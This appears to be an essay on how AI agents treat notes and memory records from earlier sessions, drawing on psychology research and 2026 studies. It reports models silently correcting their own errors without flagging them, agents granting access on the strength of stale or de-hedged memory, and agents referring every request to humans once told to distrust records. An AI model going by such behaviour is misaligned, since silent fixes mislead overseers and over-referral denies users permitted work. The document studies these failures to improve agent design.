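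The set-up also made rejection look more useful than it would normally be. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but participants whose own answer was wrong were shown the correct one as theirs and only needed to keep it. Outside the laboratory, a person who rejects a bad argument may not have a better answer.

A resumed agent can read a note before it has reached any conclusion. If people judge their own arguments leniently mainly because they agree with them, an agent at the start of a session has less reason to be lenient than a person does while writing an argument. The agent loses this advantage once it has worked from the note for an hour and made the note's conclusion part of its plan.

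### The same mistake under different labels

With language models, researchers can change a claim's label and nothing else about it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a model arithmetic and logic problems and inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its reasoning. They let the model continue and kept only the problems where it failed to correct the error. Then they asked it to audit its work and to name and correct any result that looked wrong.

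In the comparison condition, the wrong step stayed in the model's own reasoning. In the others, the researchers also repeated it word for word under an outside role label, as a message from the user, a response from a calculator tool or a block of stored memory. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the step as wrong. The study tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems per combination. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of problems on which the model flagged the error.

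| Model and type of problem | Own reasoning only | User message | Tool response | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

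In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label led to significantly more flagging, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each setting had 30 problems, so a single problem changes the rate by more than three points. The large gaps are still convincing, but the differences between outside labels are often too small to rank them reliably.

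Neither repetition of the error nor general advice to be suspicious explained the effect. Repeating the error inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the flagging rate only from 17% to 23%, and telling Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced the rate to 3%.

The role label also explained only part of the effect. Putting plain square brackets around the repeated error raised Qwen's flagging rate to 33%. With a system message, the rate was 30% when the tag was meaningless, 63% when it was "retrieved" and 70% when it was "memory". For this model, much of the effect depended on a word that presented the claim as stored or fetched.

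### Flagging an error and avoiding it

These results resemble Trouche and colleagues' finding that people found more faults in a claim once it seemed to come from someone else. But the people's answers improved, and the models' mostly did not. With the error only in its own reasoning, Qwen flagged it 17% of the time but still got 77% of the final answers right. Llama never flagged the error in arithmetic and was right 70% of the time. The outside labels made no statistically reliable difference to either model's final answers. Under the memory label, Llama flagged 87% of the errors and got 57% of the answers right, down from 70%, though the drop could be chance.

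The models had often recalculated the step correctly and moved on without mentioning the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that models have learned to respond to statements from users and tools but have had little practice at picking out and rejecting a sentence in their own reasoning. If so, the cause differs from the one in people, because the participants who wrote a bad argument appear to have been satisfied with it.

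Silent correction is still a problem for an agent that keeps notes. If it recalculates a figure without saying that the old one was wrong, both figures may end up in the log, and a later session will have to choose between them.

A further test suggests that labels can sometimes also affect answers. On arithmetic problems that Qwen had already solved correctly, a false claim placed in its own reasoning ended up in the final answer about 83% of the time. When the claim had an outside label, this happened at most 3% of the time. The 83% is hard to reconcile with Qwen's many correct answers in the main experiment, but the prompts and the selection of problems were different, so a direct comparison would be unwise.

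The models were also old by late-2026 standards, and the effect was weakest in those that already caught most errors. In a small check of 57 trials, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error under every label. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% of errors with no outside label. Newer models may therefore gain little from relabelling, at least for arithmetic. Many claims in an agent's notes are harder to check than 5 × 16, and the experiment did not cover programming or long projects.

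An inherited note is usually labelled as coming from an outside source, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that having written a note will stop an agent from criticising it. The risk is greater when the software puts a summary back into the conversation as the model's own turn, because the agent may then treat a wrong line as part of its own reasoning and never examine it separately.

### Calling a note "yours"

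The obvious way for developers to introduce the notes is with the phrase "here are your notes from the previous session." This gives the agent useful information about who wrote them, but the agent may also infer that it already agrees with the notes and that checking them would waste time.

None of these experiments tested the word "your" alone. Chen and colleagues compared a model's current reasoning with outside labels, which is a larger change than rewording the introduction to a file. Their clearest evidence about wording comes from instructions about whether to trust a memory. Qwen adopted a false claim from a memory block 3% of the time under neutral instructions, and 70% of the time when one sentence told it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Telling it to verify the claim before using it left the figure at 3%, so the model was already checking unless told not to.

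So the sentence after "your notes" matters more than the pronoun. "Continue from here" leaves open whether the notes are right, but "these steps are done, so don't repeat them" is close to the instruction that stopped Qwen from checking. Developers have a good reason to tell agents not to repeat steps, because agents that redo finished work are slow and expensive.

Telling the agent that a stranger wrote the notes would be a poor solution, because it would be false and could make the agent discard good work. Suppose a log has 20 lines, two of them wrong, and an agent rejects lines at the rates in the first experiment by Trouche and colleagues. On average, it would reject about 1.3 of the two wrong lines and about 7.4 of the 18 correct ones. People's judgements of logic problems are only a rough guide to how an agent reads a log, but any reader who becomes suspicious of everything will similarly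 reject correct lines along with wrong ones. This does less harm if rejecting a line only means running a quick test.

An introduction can identify who wrote the notes without implying that they are accurate: "You wrote these notes in an earlier session. Nobody has checked them since." This may still be too general, because Qwen gained little from being told that its thoughts might contain errors. It did better when the prompt presented the particular claim as a separate item. For the payment tests, the software could show the agent the line from the log, the time it was written and the command that runs the tests, then prompt it to say whether the line is still true.

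## When a record loses its source and its doubt

An agent can check a note that says "the payment tests pass" by running the tests, but it often can't check a note about what a user said of a colleague. It must judge that note by who said it and how sure they were, and memory systems often drop both details when they turn a conversation into notes. People also remember facts after forgetting where they came from, and psychologists have studied how they then judge those facts.

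### Facts without a source

In 1911, the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who could recall details of a story a few minutes after he read it to her. She denied that anyone had read her a story and said the details had passed through her mind by chance. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, call this source amnesia. They distinguish it from source forgetting, in which a person knows that somebody in the experiment told them the fact but names the wrong speaker.

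To measure both, two experimenters taught eight patients with severe memory disorders invented facts that they could not have learned anywhere else, such as "Bob Hope's father was a fireman". They also asked ten questions with well-known answers, such as what Al Capone did, so that "I read it in the newspaper" would sometimes be a sensible reply. They repeated each question about an invented fact after one or four other questions, and asked patients who answered correctly how they knew.

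The patients recalled about 30% of the facts. For comparison, 24 students learned a longer list. Half of them took the test a week later, when their recall had fallen to 31%. The table shows where people thought the recalled facts came from.

| Source given for a recalled fact | Patients, within minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
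| The wrong experimenter | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Somewhere else, or a guess | 39% | 3% | 6% |

After a week, the students confused the two speakers three times as often, but they still nearly always knew that one of the speakers had told them the fact. So weak memory alone doesn't explain the patients' errors. In most of these errors, the patients said they had guessed or worked out the answer. In the rest, they named a false source. One woman, for example, said she had read in a newspaper that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats.

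The comparison is inexact, because the students learned all the facts before the test while the patients had questions repeated as they went along. Schacter and colleagues also expect that healthy people would show source amnesia after months or years; few people, for example, remember who first told them that George Washington was president.

When two speakers present dozens of facts, it might also be hard to remember who said what. Schacter, Osowiecki and colleagues (1994), in *Source Memory*, tested whether this explains why older adults often have trouble remembering sources. Each of the 32 facts had its own speaker, and older adults still remembered sources less well than young adults did. Having too few speakers therefore can't be the whole reason for their difficulty.

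### Familiar names that seem famous

A person who forgets where a memory came from may still find its content familiar and misjudge why. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* describes a ticket agent who was robbed and later picked a sailor out of a police lineup because he looked familiar. The sailor had an alibi, and his face was familiar because the agent had served him several times before the robbery.

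Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced a similar mistake with names. In one experiment, 40 students read aloud the names of people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half the students also had to listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits as they read. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names they had read was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous names from a longer list. So anyone who remembered reading a name had a conclusive reason to reject it.

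| | Recognised the names they had read | Called those names famous | Called new unknown names famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 63% | 19% | 31% |
| Distracted while reading | 30% | 27% | 17% |

Students who had paid attention were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it. For distracted students, reading a name made it seem more famous. If students called a name famous only when they failed to recognise it, then

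$$P(\text{famous} \mid \text{not recognised}) = \frac{P(\text{famous})}{1 - P(\text{recognised})}$$

This gives 0.19/0.37, or 51%, for the attentive students and 0.27/0.70, or 39%, for the distracted ones. The same correction for new names gives 31% and 19%. In both groups, reading a name therefore made it about 20 percentage points more likely to seem famous if the student didn't recognise it. Distraction didn't reduce the familiarity, but it made students less able to tell where it came from.

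Distraction during the fame test had much the same effect. Students who read the names with full attention but judged them while listening to digits called 28% of the old names famous, compared with 14% of the new ones. They had presumably stored the source well enough but were too distracted to look for it. Jacoby and colleagues report that a longer delay between reading and judging has a similar effect.

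### When a warning wears off

People can also be persuaded by a claim they had good reason to doubt. In 1949, Carl Hovland and colleagues reported that a message from an unreliable source had little effect on people's attitudes at first but more later, a pattern called the sleeper effect. They suggested that people discounted the message while its source was easy to recall, but not once they had forgotten the source. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the idea to warning labels on fake news, where a reader may remember the story after its link with the label has weakened.

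*Source memory for advertisements* shows part of this pattern. At first, participants rated product claims labeled as advertising much less credible than claims attributed to a trustworthy tester. At a later test, the source made much less difference. But credibility ratings fell on average, so the gap may have narrowed mainly because people lost confidence in the tester's claims. That would still be a loss of source information, but the advertising claims would not have become more credible.

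Forgetting the source might also explain why people find repeated statements more believable. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that this explanation predicts that the effect will grow over time, whereas explanations based on a statement feeling familiar or easy to read predict that it will shrink. The effect alone is therefore poor evidence that people have forgotten a source.

### From "I think" to a fact

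Some memory products for agents use a language model to extract short statements from a conversation. Agents search those statements in later sessions instead of the conversation. Suppose a user says, "I think Alice was promoted to admin." The model stores "Alice was promoted to admin". Months later, someone asks an agent to give Alice access to a restricted system. The agent finds the statement and agrees, although Alice has since lost the role.

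Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested a case like this with two products, mem0 and LangMem. In each of four invented conversations, someone mentioned early on that Alice was an admin, and unrelated talk followed. Her role later changed to "viewer", which allowed much less. When the conversation included the change, both products updated their records, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the flat statement that she had been promoted, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. The remark about Alice was true when it was made, and nobody had tried to mislead the agent.

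The rewriting step removed the doubt. Both products stored a hedged remark as a flat statement in all five phrasings, while a store that kept each message word for word never did. With other extraction models, mem0 dropped the hedge in four or five of the five phrasings. A third product, Zep, never turned "probably an admin" into a fact in 12 cases, but it dropped "rumor has it" in 11 of 12. Zep also kept the original message, so a careful reader could still have found the doubt.

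Kwon then directly gave agents a single false line about Alice's role, varying its wording and stated source. The table shows how often the agents wrongly granted access.

| Line in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement, no source | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat statement from "a user" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
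| Flat statement from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure appears about 15 times because of the mix of requests in the test, so the matching results are not independent evidence. Comparing the upper and lower halves of the table is more useful. Agents treated a user's word much like an official record, with Claude Haiku the only clear exception, but most of them responded strongly to "probably". When a flat statement wrongly gave Alice too low a role, the three models tested refused all her legitimate requests, so a willingness to grant requests doesn't explain this pattern.

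Adding "reportedly" had almost no effect, and four of the five models granted as much access as they had for a flat statement. Their explanations suggest different reasons. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not mention the doubt in any of the 19 grants examined for each, while Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19. In signal detection terms, Sonnet could tell that the evidence was weak but had a lax criterion, while the other two seem to have missed the cue. However, a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its decision.

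A hedge matters because it can change which action is best. Suppose wrongly granting access costs nine times as much as needlessly asking for confirmation. If p is the chance that Alice is an admin, granting has the lower expected cost only when

$$9(1-p) < p, \quad \text{so } p > 0.9$$

If an agent reads a note that says a claim is "probably" true and takes that to mean 75% likely, it should ask before granting a request that depends on the claim. If the note states the same claim without "probably" and the agent takes it to be 95% likely, it should grant the request. The agent can therefore reason correctly from the note and still grant a request it should have asked about.

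These scenarios were small and artificial, and they don't show how often such errors happen in real use. The models in the table are also well behind current models. GPT-5.4, a stronger model in the same study, discounted hearsay almost completely, but even a stronger model can't respond to a hedge that is no longer in the record.

### Why the agents did not catch the error

Models often flagged a wrong arithmetic step once researchers had labelled it as stored memory, but they accepted a wrong statement about Alice. A memory label may prompt a model to check a claim, and a model can check arithmetic by recalculating 5 × 16. It can't work out Alice's role from the note, and the conversation that would have shown the user's doubt is gone, so it has nothing to check the statement against.

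Warnings have the same limitation. When Kwon added a remark that Alice's role was unverified, wrong grants fell from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet but did not change for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. An instruction not to trust the record stopped the wrong grants in all five models, but the models then referred every request to a human, even when the record was correct.

Agents did much better with a second source. Given an official staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time and referred nothing to a human. The directory was always correct, so this was the best case. A directory copied from the same memory store would have repeated the mistake.

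### Forgetting and rewriting

People usually lose a source gradually, as the students who learned the invented facts did over a week. But when a model writes a note and leaves out the doubt expressed in the conversation, the doubt is missing from the note from the start, and the note will read the same a year later.

The closest human parallel is probably the student who read names while listening for odd numbers. The distraction left the student with a familiar name but no usable memory of its source, much as extraction keeps a clear statement but drops its hedge. The student could not go back and store the name properly, but the extraction model still has the original sentence in its input when it writes.

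The loss of source and doubt is easier to prevent in an agent. Kwon told the extraction model to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of age that the speaker had included. Some hedges still disappeared, but for hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent asked a human 70% of the time instead of 35%. The store still captured the fact in all five phrasings, and statements the user had made confidently stayed usable.

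Each time an agent summarizes a note again, it may drop the doubt the note expressed. If a hedge has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. Copying the original sentence into each new summary preserves the hedge and keeps the record of who said it.

### Claims tied to their evidence

Developers can also design the memory format to separate what someone said from what the system concluded. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MEMIR that does this, and cites the source-monitoring framework as its model. MEMIR keeps three kinds of entry. Evidence is the exact wording of part of a conversation. Cues are names, times and topics that help with searching. Claims are statements that the system may treat as facts.

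Every claim must have at least one piece of evidence. If S is the set of stored excerpts and sup(x) is the set that supports claim x, the rule is

$$\varnothing \neq \operatorname{sup}(x) \subseteq S$$

A search in MEMIR may find an excerpt or a name, but MEMIR passes these to the answering model only with a claim they are linked to. The model also receives the claim's evidence and any times attached to the claim. In one example, a search found an early plan for 3 p.m. and a later change to 4 p.m., and MEMIR passed on 4 p.m. as the answer and 3 p.m. as history.

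On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR's average score was 48.3, against 40.7 for the next best system. It scored 32.3 on resolving contradictions (next best 20.6) and 37.5 on declining to answer when it lacked the information (next best 25.0). On another test, LoCoMo, it led in most categories, but with GPT-4.1-mini, four other systems got higher marks from the judging model on questions that required combining several facts.

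Both tests grade the final answer, so these gains don't show that MEMIR makes fewer source errors. A system can score well while crediting a fact to the wrong person, or lose marks by reasoning badly from correctly attributed facts. In their survey of provenance, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from evidence to decision.

The rule also allows the error about Alice. The claim "Alice is an admin" could point to the excerpt "I think Alice was promoted to admin" and meet the requirement for evidence, even though the claim is more certain than the excerpt. MEMIR would at least show the answering model both the claim and the excerpt, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether the model would detect the difference.

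### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

A note can keep its source and exact wording and still become wrong because something it depended on has changed. "The payment tests pass" may have been true until someone updated the payment library. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied this problem in simulated projects where an agent publishes software and other items. In one example, an agent verifies a library called grouse. The library uses a model called aspen, which someone signed with a security key called onyx. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. Six sessions later, the user asks the agent to publish grouse.

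The agent's notes contain an accurate record that grouse passed, and nothing in that record mentions the key. An item v passes at time t only if it has no fault of its own and everything it rests on also passes:

$$\text{pass}_t(v) = \text{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u} \text{pass}_t(u)$$

Here u stands for each item that v directly depends on. A memory that stores facts separately doesn't record these links, so the agent has to infer them from whatever notes its search returns.

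The researchers' system, Tether, records what each verdict depends on when the agent writes it down. Before showing the agent an old "passed", Tether follows those links through the entire store. If anything it finds has failed or has a newer version, it marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent usually checks again. The table shows how often an agent published an item that should have failed.

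| Where the fault was | Separate facts | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| In the item itself | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| One step away | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Two steps away | 61.5% | 0.4% |
| Three or more steps away | 70.8% | 0.3% |

Across all faults at least one step away, Tether cut unsafe publication from 62% to 0.3% and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every old verdict after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

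Tether works only if the agent records the links. In the main test, the user explained what an item depended on in the same message that asked the agent to verify it. When the explanation came in an earlier session than the request, the agent published 9.4% of the items with a fault further up the chain, and when it came in a later session, 22.1%. The agent published only 1 of 370 such items when the chain of links was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. It is easiest for the agent to record a dependency while it is reaching its conclusion, just as it is easiest to keep a hedge while it can still see the user's sentence.

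Tether would not have helped with Alice. It can withdraw a conclusion only after a change has been recorded in the store, and nobody had recorded that she had lost her role.

### Errors an agent repeats to itself

An agent that has stored a false claim may retrieve it, repeat it in an answer and save that answer as another record. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, so that no model could know the answer from training. The store began with ten records, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store, which kept every record.

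Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly true one, and only 8 in between, so an average would describe almost none of them. The runs split this way because a model became more likely to repeat the false figure as more of the records it read contained it. Copies of one mistake then looked like agreement, although they were no more independent than the user's opinion and an agent's restatement of it. The students made a similar mistake when they took a name's familiarity as evidence of fame, though it was familiar only because they had read it earlier.

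Correct records have most effect while the store is small. Adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This lowers the false share by about 9% with ten records, but by less than 1% with 150. In the experiments, the same number of verified entries helped more early than late. An agent that can make only a few checks should therefore use some of them on its first notes about a topic, before later notes build on them.

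A rule that admitted new records only if they agreed with the existing majority made things worse. Once most of the stored records were false, the rule kept corrections out, and the share of false records rose to 99.3% for every model.

The danger may be smaller in practice than in this set-up. When Chen and colleagues used real facts, models were less likely to copy a false version of a fact they had already learned well. Searching by similarity instead of at random changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by up to 50 percentage points. Many agents can also edit or delete their notes, which this store did not allow.

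Marking where each record came from improved the results only when the mark was related to whether the record was true. The label "written by the agent in session 12" won't help a reader choose between two figures if session 12 was wrong as often as the others. The label "copied from the company's accounts" would help, provided the agent adds it only when it has opened the accounts.
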